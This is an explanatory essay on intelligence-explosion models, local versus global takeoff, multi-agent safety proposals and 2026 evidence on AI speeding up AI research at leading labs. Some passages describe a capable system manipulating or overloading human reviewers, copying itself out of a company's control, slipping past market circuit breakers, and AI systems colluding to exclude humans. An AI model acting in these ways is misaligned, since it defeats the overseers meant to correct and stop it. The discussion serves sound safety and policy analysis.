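A feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate growth alone may do so in combination with others. Suppose AI researchers work on both software and chips, and their number is proportional to software efficiency times chip quality. If each doubling of research brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip quality, growth from either loop alone would slow down, since both numbers are below 1. With both loops running, each doubling of research leads to 1.2 further doublings of research, so growth accelerates.

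Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model growth across a network of industries. Progress in one sector makes researchers in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. They find that tasks AI cannot yet do would not prevent this if automation of those tasks advances fast enough.

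The six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated at the start, and nobody knows when or whether that will happen. A more robust result is that the conditions for a runaway apply to the whole network. An economy that includes software research might explode even if software research could not sustain an explosion on its own. That event would be hard to classify as either recursive self-improvement or collective intelligence, because AI would be improving AI, but no single system would be improving itself fast enough to explain the growth.

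### Growth that never reaches infinity

Equations such as dI/dt = c·I^(1+e) treat improvement as continuous, so that every gain immediately helps with the next, but real AI systems improve in steps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this difference matters more than most modelers have assumed. He calls the time that one cycle of the feedback loop takes the generation time.

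The curve with e = 0.2 becomes infinite after 10 years. If improvements take effect only once a year, each year's gain is instead 0.5·I^1.2, where I is the level at the start of that year. Intelligence then rises to 1.5 after one year, 10 after five and about 370 after ten. This is still faster than exponential, because the percentage gain rises every year, but the total is finite because it comes from only ten finite gains.

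Ord proves that in models of this kind, a singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and gains to add up without limit. If every generation takes at least a week, there is no singularity, however large each improvement is. But a singularity does occur if generation times halve each round, even if each round adds only the same fixed amount.

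Generation times almost certainly have a lower limit. Ord estimates that a new technology for making chips may take decades, better training methods take months, and changes to the software around a model can take seconds. He expects the very fast improvement loops to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones also advance. He thinks an explosion would probably begin at the pace of human research and speed up while AI shortened the generation time. It would then settle into much faster exponential growth before flattening near some limit.

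Group effects can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. In one of Ord's examples, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log(A) because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. This gives dA/dt = A·log(A), so the slight benefit is enough to turn exponential growth into an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, with time in suitable units, A reaches 6.6 after one unit, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it never becomes infinite.

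Self-improving AI could still advance quickly and be dangerous. Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### What a curve could reveal

Researchers with a perfect record of AI progress could see that the growth rate had been rising, but not which scenario had caused the rise. They could work out only the value of e, which is mk − b. A value of 0.2 could come from AI researchers who multiply as fast as their software improves (m = 1, k = 0.6, b = 0.4). It could also come from people whose tools make them more productive in a field where ideas are easier to find (m = 0.5, k = 0.8, b = 0.2).

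Kremer ran into this problem with population. The historical growth rates also fit a model in which people contribute nothing to technology, and technology instead speeds up its own growth with an exponent of about 4. He rejected this model partly because it implies that each doubling of technology multiplies its growth rate by eight, and modern growth rates have not risen nearly that much. The cause became clearer only when he compared societies that had no technological contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations advanced faster.

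A rising growth rate might not come from feedback. If investors double their spending on AI research each year and then start to triple it, progress will speed up even though better AI did not cause the extra research. Detecting a feedback loop requires knowing how much of the rise in R came from the rise in A.

The choice of what to measure can also hide the driver. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that most models in this literature measure AI research only in units of efficiency. In those units, a thousand more copies of an ordinary AI researcher may count the same as one brilliant one, which removes much of the difference between a larger group and a smarter machine before the analysis begins. Ord notes that models in which A is efficiency describe an explosion of labor more than one of intelligence. AI might also keep getting cheaper without limit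 and still be poor at work whose quality is hard to check.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes, which is impressive but not mysterious when the tasks are narrow. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, behaves somewhat like this.

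A growth curve can still rule out some drivers. If capability doubled every three months for two years, children with selected genes could not be the cause, because they would still be too young. New chip factories could not be the cause either if none had opened in that time. But a new model and a better-organized group of agents can both arrive within weeks, so the speed of growth helps least in distinguishing self-improving AI from emergent intelligence, the two scenarios that are hardest to tell apart.

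Even a runaway is hard to identify from a growth curve. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third looks like the start of a singularity, but Ord shows that if the pattern continued, growth would stay finite at every date. Conversely, returns that look weak today might strengthen later. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future of the process, so data from any limited period are at best suggestive.

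The most useful evidence would come from measurements taken within the self-improvement loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several quantities that economists have yet to estimate, including the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Companies could also record how much of each improvement came from better models, more copies of the same model, better organization and people. Researchers could then see directly what makes R rise, which they can't learn from a curve of total progress.

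## One project or many: where the gains are concentrated

Whether one company could leave the rest of the world behind depends on both what drives AI progress and how quickly other companies catch up. Suppose the leading company's AI doubles in capability at regular intervals, and its rivals copy each improvement three months later. If the AI doubles once a year, it stays about 19% more capable than its rivals' AI. If it doubles every week, it stays about 8,000 times as capable, because 13 doublings fit into three months. If it doubles every week but rivals need only a week to copy each improvement, it stays twice as capable.

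In general, the lead is a factor of 2^(L/D), where L is the time rivals need to copy an improvement and D is the time AI takes to double. Which driver is at work largely determines D, while L depends on secrecy, theft, staff moving between companies and how similar their systems are. A strong feedback loop therefore makes a large lead more likely but does not guarantee one. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the lead grows even if rivals copy just as quickly.

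### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI system could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, and "foom" is their slang for a sudden takeoff. Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's view as a guess that one AI could go from weak and unnoticed to taking over the world within a few weeks, largely by improving itself.

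Hanson guessed that an economy run by machine workers might take between a week and a month to double. He expected the whole world economy to speed up, because gains would come from many sources and spread through trade and copying.

To explain his doubts, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. Its staff build tools that help them build better tools, and keep the improvements secret until they can produce almost anything more cheaply than everyone else. He thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart had the right ideas years before most people, along with a skilled team and working prototypes, but his laboratory lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson saw no sign that the team's tools had made it radically more productive, even at making tools. He concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large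 community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. Better software did not give Engelbart's programmers better brains, whereas an AI system could use its gains to enlarge, speed up or redesign its own mind. He also argued that a crowd cannot replace a better mind. In his view, four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years.

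He also answered people who found a few weeks absurdly short by pointing out that a 2-gigahertz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in one week. That is a great deal of computation, but we can't tell from the number of steps how much improvement it would bring.

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about what spreads gains. Hanson pointed out that farming and industry had spread more widely than earlier breakthroughs in evolution, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky later argued that knowledge crossing borders keeps the country with the most knowledge from pulling further and further ahead, even if knowledge makes more knowledge easier to find. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3% because China could easily adopt what others already knew. Chimpanzees could not adopt the genes that improved human brains, so they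 fell further behind. The dispute is therefore partly about whether improvements in AI will spread between projects, as ideas spread between countries, or stay within one project, as genes stay within a species.

### Local and global explosions

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky described two extremes, which differ in several ways.

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | AI systems differ so much that improvements to one are of little use to another | AI systems are similar enough to trade code and knowledge |
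| Projects | Few, and they keep their research secret | Many, and selling an innovation pays better than hiding it |
| Source of progress | Mainly the leading system's improvements to itself | Mainly the world economy of AI systems and published research |
| Size of leads | A lead of seven days can become an unbridgeable gap | Laggards catch up, so leads stay small |
| Result | One system that can restrict all the others | Much trade and no global coordination |

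AI improves AI whether the gains go to one project or many, so recursive self-improvement alone does not make an explosion local. Yudkowsky leaned toward the local extreme mainly because he expected very large returns from AI that improves itself. In a deliberately exaggerated example, a simple trick brings superintelligence within five seconds of its discovery. A rival is unlikely to find the same trick in that time, so the first project wins. The argument is sound for explosions that happen much faster than rivals can copy advances, but it has little bearing on one that takes years.

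His second reason was that AI designs were too different to share improvements easily. He thought Hanson had a good argument that this might change, and was impressed by how much faster chess programs had progressed once their developers shared code. Designs have since converged. In 2026 the leading companies mostly train the same general kind of neural network, and some advances spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. But only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they keep many of their methods secret, as in the local scenario.

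Yudkowsky suspected that he and Hanson also disagreed about how much AI progress comes from a few large insights rather than laborious detail. A single project might find a large insight and keep it to itself, but it is unlikely to be the first to find thousands of small ones. *From AGI to ASI* attributes past gains in AI software efficiency largely to many small changes, which supports Hanson's view of AI progress so far.

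That evidence would matter less once AI did most of the research. A company with a hundred thousand AI researchers might find the thousands of small improvements by itself and no longer need the community that Engelbart lacked. Hanson's best reply is that the company would still need chips, electricity and equipment from others. He listed such dependence among the factors that keep competitors close together, since a winner's suppliers share in its gains. But dependence spreads money more reliably than capability, because suppliers can become rich without learning how to build the winner's AI.

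### Improvement without a self-improving agent

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that AI could rapidly improve AI without any single system improving itself. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his model, Comprehensive AI Services, as the view that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many task-specific AI services than from a single agent.

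For example, one service might design a new model, another might write the code to train it, and another might test the result. None would need a goal beyond its current task, and each would stop when that task was done. The new model could then power better versions of all the services, which would develop the next model sooner.

Drexler's model separates self-improvement from agency, but it leaves open whether the gains would be concentrated in one project, because the services could belong to one company or to hundreds. Self-improvement and agency may also be hard to keep separate, since customers often want one AI agent to handle a whole job. If such an agent took over the design, training and testing of new models, Drexler's self-improvement loop would look much more like Yudkowsky's.

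Tomašev and colleagues apply a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In their example, one agent divides the work on a financial report among others that search for filings, extract figures and write code to analyze trends. It then combines their results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

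The example may show a difference in tools more than in intelligence. If the first agent could also search, read filings and run code, it might not need the others. A patchwork of agents would come first only if such combinations filled the gaps in AI's abilities before a single model did.

Tomašev and colleagues rely partly on an economic argument. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper models that are good enough, and developers build specialists and ways to connect them. This is a good reason to expect a large market of different agents, but a weaker reason to expect that market to reach general intelligence first, since an expensive model could get there before it was worth using for everyday work. The poor results on Moltbook also showed that connecting agents is not enough to produce general intelligence.

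A patchwork could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals, coordinated the work, and hired people only for narrow tasks or physical jobs. Licklider wanted the reverse, with people setting the goals.

### Four combinations

Collective intelligence can be local too. *From AGI to ASI* describes both decentralized markets of agents and centralized groups whose members may all be copies of one agent. The table combines the driver with locality. In the first row, AI designs better AI. In the second, the models can stay the same while the group gets better at dividing and coordinating work and reinvests what it saves.

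| Driver | Gains stay in one project | Gains spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | One company's AI discovers better ways to train its successors. The company keeps them secret, and its lead grows from weeks to the equivalent of decades. | Hundreds of companies use AI to develop better AI. They buy one another's tools and copy new methods within weeks, so all of them improve at about the same pace. |
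| Collective intelligence | One company runs a million copies of a model as an automated research organization. The copies keep finding better ways to work together, and the savings pay for more copies. | Agents and people from thousands of organizations trade services and share results. The network solves problems that no participant could, and its members use the gains to specialize further. |

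Yudkowsky's expectations fit the upper left cell, and his global extreme fits the upper right. Evans and colleagues, who think past leaps in intelligence were social, expect something like the lower right. The lower left could occur if a company kept the best way to organize a million copies of an AI as secret as its training methods. This case is easy to overlook because people tend to associate collectives with openness and self-improvement with secrecy.

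Gains that spread across many AI systems might still not reach people. Yudkowsky noted that human brains cannot install a newly discovered thinking method. He thought that in a global intelligence explosion, people could resemble a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. Unless some AI systems had the specific goal of helping people, investing in other AI systems would bring better returns than investing in people.

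### Safeguards for one system

Tomašev and colleagues point out that most safety methods assume a single powerful system. Its developer can train it to behave well, monitor its reasoning, test its capabilities and add safeguards before release. These methods suit a local explosion because the people who could intervene work directly with the system, but they must do so before it becomes too capable to test or contain.

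The same methods could miss a capability that arises from combining systems. Suppose a rule forbids companies to release any AI that can design an advanced computer chip without human help. Four companies test their agents and release them after each one fails to design a chip. A customer then connects the agents, and together they design one. Every company followed the rule, but nobody had tested the agents together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system, and proposes monitoring both single agents and groups for AGI-level abilities.

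Testing one system at a time could also fail inside a single company, because a test of one copy of a model would reveal little about what a million coordinated copies could do. This problem should be easier to fix than it would be across several companies, because one company owns all the copies and can test them together, record their messages and limit how many it runs.

### Institutions for many agents

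Evans and colleagues propose "institutional alignment" for a world with billions of agents. Developers usually train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this method to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work on that scale. They would rely more on institutions with defined roles, much as a court depends on the roles of judge, attorney and jury more than on who fills them. People would still hold some roles in these institutions, and AI systems would check one another. For example, a labor department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether another branch of government was using AI lawfully.

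This proposal works only if the auditors can understand the systems they audit. If one company's AI were far ahead, the labor department's system might approve software it could not evaluate. Even if no company had a lead, an auditor that was a copy of the model under review might share its blind spots. Evans and colleagues argue that fear of a single runaway machine leads to policies against a technology that may never exist, but a policy can be worthwhile even if the disaster it guards against is unlikely.

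Tomašev and colleagues offer more detailed rules, built around a controlled market for AI agents:

- Each agent has an identity tied to its legal owner and access only to what its registered role requires.
- For high-risk tasks, it deposits money that it loses if an overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
- Automatic circuit breakers respond to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions. They can raise fees, slow down particular agents or pause all nonessential activity.
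- If a group's abilities start to rise too quickly, overseers can limit its computing power or disable tools for self-modification.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a market may be easier to govern than a single AGI because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret the thinking inside a model. That advantage depends on agents doing their important business within the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a default in which agents take part in the existing human economy, so someone would have to build the controlled market and persuade or require companies to use it. Safety checks also cost money, which could put careful agents at a disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for agents with safety certificates.

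Safety also conflicts with usefulness. A completely isolated market would be safer but could do little for anyone outside it, while each connection to the outside gives a dangerous system a possible way out. Important actions could require human approval, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might manipulate the reviewers or send them more requests than they could check.

A local explosion could bypass most of these rules. An AI system that improved itself in its developer's data center would make no trades, so it would not trip a circuit breaker triggered by unusual trading. Tomašev and colleagues require every agent to meet safety standards before it enters the market, but the explosion might happen before then.

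Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether institutions would protect people from AI systems that did not care about them. Hanson argued that such systems would need laws and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves. They would struggle to agree to get rid of people without damaging those institutions, so they would have reason to leave people's protections in place. Yudkowsky thought AI systems could easily agree to exclude slow, defenseless humans. He later suggested that they might come to trust one another by inspecting each other's code, a form of assurance people could not offer. Hanson's argument is strongest while AI systems depend on the same courts, contracts and property rights as people, and weakens if they can build separate institutions that work better for them.

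### Warning and the power to stop

An intelligence explosion within one company could give outsiders very little warning. Employees might notice that research was speeding up or that their internal AI was far better than the version customers used, but the public would learn of it only if the company disclosed it or inspectors had access. However, relatively few people would have to act to stop it. The company's managers could halt the work, or a government could order them to, as long as they knew in time and the system had not copied itself elsewhere.

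An intelligence explosion spread across many projects would probably leave more public evidence, including new products, falling prices and published research. It would be hard to decide when to act on that evidence, since a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. They also warn that a patchwork AGI could emerge suddenly if someone introduced a much better system for assigning work to agents.

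The value of waiting for more evidence depends on which kind of explosion is coming. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would understand the problem better later. That advice is reasonable if AI advances gradually and in public, but much riskier if the decisive change could happen inside one company within weeks.

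No single company or country could stop an intelligence explosion spread across many projects. If one paused, customers could turn to its competitors, which might speed up. *From AGI to ASI* lists deliberate slowdown as a possible limit on progress but notes that economic pressure and international rivalry could override it, especially without effective global oversight. Stopping every project would require governments to agree, and a general halt would disrupt every business that relied on AI agents.

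The network might still have only a few points of control, even if it has many users. Thousands of organizations can own agents that run on models from a handful of companies, with chips from even fewer. Those suppliers could restrict a large part of the network by cutting off access, although they would have less control over models that users had downloaded to run on their own computers.

Yudkowsky considered a local explosion winner-take-all, so the leading project would have to give its AI acceptable goals before the explosion began. In a global explosion, he thought it would help if even some of the AI systems cared about people, because they would control part of the world's resources. He also thought the balance between a local and a global explosion might be close enough for policy to tip it. A government that concentrated talent and computers in one careful project could make that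 project easier to supervise but would make a local explosion more likely.

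## What drives AI research in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 the leading AI laboratories combine the possible drivers of an intelligence explosion. Their researchers use AI tools, thousands of AI agents work alongside them, and the models they train help build the next ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures that year on how much of the research AI does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written with access to the company's internal data, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up its own development, but that doesn't show that the process can sustain itself or continue without people.

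### One research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would make fewer mistakes in long calculations if it practiced on a new kind of problem. Someone has to choose this idea over others, create the problems, write the code, try the idea on small models and work out whether the improvement is real. If it is, the team adds the idea to the next main training run. The resulting model then helps with the next cycle.

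OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides such work into six phases, using a classification by the research organization Epoch AI. The table applies these phases to the example, and its last column is based on the two companies' own accounts.

| Phase | In the example | Who or what does it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose the idea and give it computing time | People; planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write |
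| Design | Work out which problems to create and how to test them | People set the goal, and AI can often supply the method |
| Build | Create the problems and write the code | Mostly agents, with people directing and reviewing |
| Run | Train the small models, then the main one | Computers, with agents increasingly watching the runs and fixing faults |
| Analyze | Decide whether the improvement is real | Agents and people, but people judge which results to trust |
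| Communicate | Report the result and discuss what to do next | People, with growing help from agents |

A failure in any phase can delay the whole cycle, and faster coding does not shorten model training.

### What the laboratories measure

Both companies report their own figures, and the best known concern code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and studies of developers elsewhere also found that output rose less than activity. In the title of a note, METR puts the gain for Anthropic's researchers at plausibly more than twofold.

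In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey at Anthropic. It recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

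In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

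The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. A task counts toward the 26% only when it moves from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, steady improvement would move them up at about the same time. The index also depends on judgments about what happened in each task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew these judgments from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The most important limitation is that the index measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done.

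OpenAI measures activity in its research organization. In mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor there, up from less than one before June. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Researchers also ran more experiments each, although OpenAI notes that they had much more computing power than in 2025.

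On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI found that its researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of their main internal channels, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with faulty experiments. They apparently take these problems to agents instead. This bears on collective intelligence because adding agents to a network of people can reduce how much the people in it communicate with each other.

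### How well AI does research

Anthropic runs the same test of research skill on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training would speed up by far less than 52 times, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

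That test has a fixed goal and a result that a computer can check. In a more open-ended experiment, researchers and AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored their results on a scale from 0%, the performance of the weak supervisor, to 100%, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents that shared their findings reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which used about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

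Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for the next step, given the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

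These were all moments when the person could have done better. In 127 other moments, when the person's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview had these success rates in general, more than about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be wrong turns for it to make better choices than they did overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is a sign of progress, but it does not show that a model could take over directing a project.

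A little evidence comes from outside the companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but they agree with Anthropic's view that Claude is good at executing experiments and much weaker at judging which goals to pursue.

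### Evidence that progress has sped up

METR tried to measure the output of AI research, rather than inputs such as code, agents and tasks. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast scores had risen before and since October 2025.

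The table shows their results beside two estimates from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The Opus 5.5 figure comes from the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the Haiku 5.5 figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
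| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The first three figures are successive attempts to measure much the same acceleration, not three different periods, so together they do not show a curve that is still rising. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

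METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

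Faster progress could have a simpler cause than AI. In May, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might owe its strength to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help.

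Outsiders can't check this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He evidently thinks that rivals could copy at least some of the gains, and that secrecy is keeping those gains inside Anthropic for now.

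METR's estimate is also far below that of Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. If AI made 55% of a research cycle 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole cycle would only be about twice as fast.

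### Whether the loop sustains itself

Doubling the pace of AI progress could be a one-time gain, like those Hanson expected from faster or better thinking. In a self-sustaining loop, each new model would speed up progress again, by more than the growing difficulty of making further advances slowed it down.

METR's comparison isn't enough to tell which of these is happening because it uses only two rates, one from before October 2025 and one from after. Two rates can show that progress sped up once, but it takes at least three to show that it sped up again. The first rate may also have been unusually low, which would make the increase look larger. And the index covers mostly tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at those than at the rest of research.

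Some signs suggest that the loop is getting stronger. METR thinks AI's contribution to the acceleration has grown over time, and it saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in the second finding, because it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration", which a company can cross while people remain essential to every project.

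Other evidence suggests that people still limit the pace. Anthropic's engineers produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its employees now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from using AI as an assistant. Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) interprets the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, gains on general benchmarks do not necessarily produce the equal gains in research that a self-sustaining loop would require.

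In December 2025, a skeptic could fairly claim that nobody had shown an AI system improving itself autonomously. Anthropic's own index supports the same claim for August 2026, when no part of the work it measured had reached AL5. At the end of 2025, this was a reason to doubt that AI was contributing much to its own progress. It was a weaker reason by November 2026, because there was independent, though partly secret, evidence that AI had caused most of a large acceleration without being autonomous. Full autonomy may therefore be a poor sign to wait for, because AI progress could speed up a lot before anyone observed full autonomy.

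### What would happen if one part were missing

No published study separates the contributions of people, groups of agents and better models. Such a study would have to estimate how the pace of progress would change if one of these were removed and everything else stayed the same. Three thought experiments, which are not taken from the literature, illustrate this by removing each in turn.

#### Remove the people

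If the people at an AI laboratory left today, progress there would almost certainly slow sharply, because they set the priorities, correct the AI agents in the middle of long tasks and decide which results go into the main training run. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

However, no laboratory has tried this, and human intervention doesn't prove that the work would fail without it, since some interventions may only save time. People also slow the agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Without that wait, they could work up to five times as long in the same sessions, given enough computers to run them.

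So the answer could change quickly. At present, unsupervised agents would probably lose more through mistakes than they would gain by not waiting for people. Once the gain is larger, removing people from a task would speed it up, and competition would give companies a reason to do so. A laboratory could check whether it has reached that point by giving agents a random sample of research tasks to do unsupervised and comparing the results with those of supervised tasks.

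#### Stop the agents from exchanging work

Suppose a laboratory kept all its agents and researchers, but no agent could read another's notes, reuse its results or hand it part of a task. If research slowed sharply, that would mean the agents' cooperation had mattered. If it hardly slowed, the agents would be more like 30,000 separate assistants than a society.

The published figures are not enough to answer this question. Counts of agents and of the hours they run are the same whether or not the agents cooperate. The experiment in which Claude agents reached 97% comes closest to an answer, because the agents shared their findings as they worked. But *When AI builds itself* gives no result for agents that worked separately with the same total computing power, so the advantage over the two researchers might have come from sharing, from 800 hours of work or from Claude's skill at the task. In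 other experiments on teams of agents, working together helped with some tasks and hurt with others.

A complete ban on exchange would also be hard to define. When an engineer merges code that one agent wrote, every other agent can build on it, even if the agents never message each other. A laboratory that stopped this would no longer have a common codebase. A more useful experiment would block direct communication between agents and let people pass on whatever they thought worth sharing.

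#### Freeze the models

The most direct way to separate recursive self-improvement from collective intelligence would be to have a laboratory's researchers keep developing new models but do all their work with today's models. They could still write better tools, keep better notes and find better ways to divide work among agents. If research kept getting faster, the cause would be the organization or its growing resources. If it stopped getting faster, better models would have been the driver.

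The data do not settle this either, but two findings suggest that new models matter a great deal. Anthropic's engineers began merging more code in 2025, when Claude became able to run code, and the amount rose more steeply in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Employees who used the newest internal model also claimed twice the productivity gain that staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But people were learning to manage agents during the same months, and they might have improved with the old models too.

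OpenAI came close to a partial freeze by accident. On August 7, it restricted its new model Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. The amount they used for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently found other uses for the computers, but OpenAI did not report whether they made as much progress, and a week would have been too short to tell.

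A laboratory could test whether new models speed up its research by giving two similar teams the same amount of computing power for six months. One team would keep the same model, and the other would get each new model as it arrived. Any growing gap between the teams would be due to the better models. If the team with the old model sped up almost as much as the other, the gains credited to new models would have come mainly from better ways of working.
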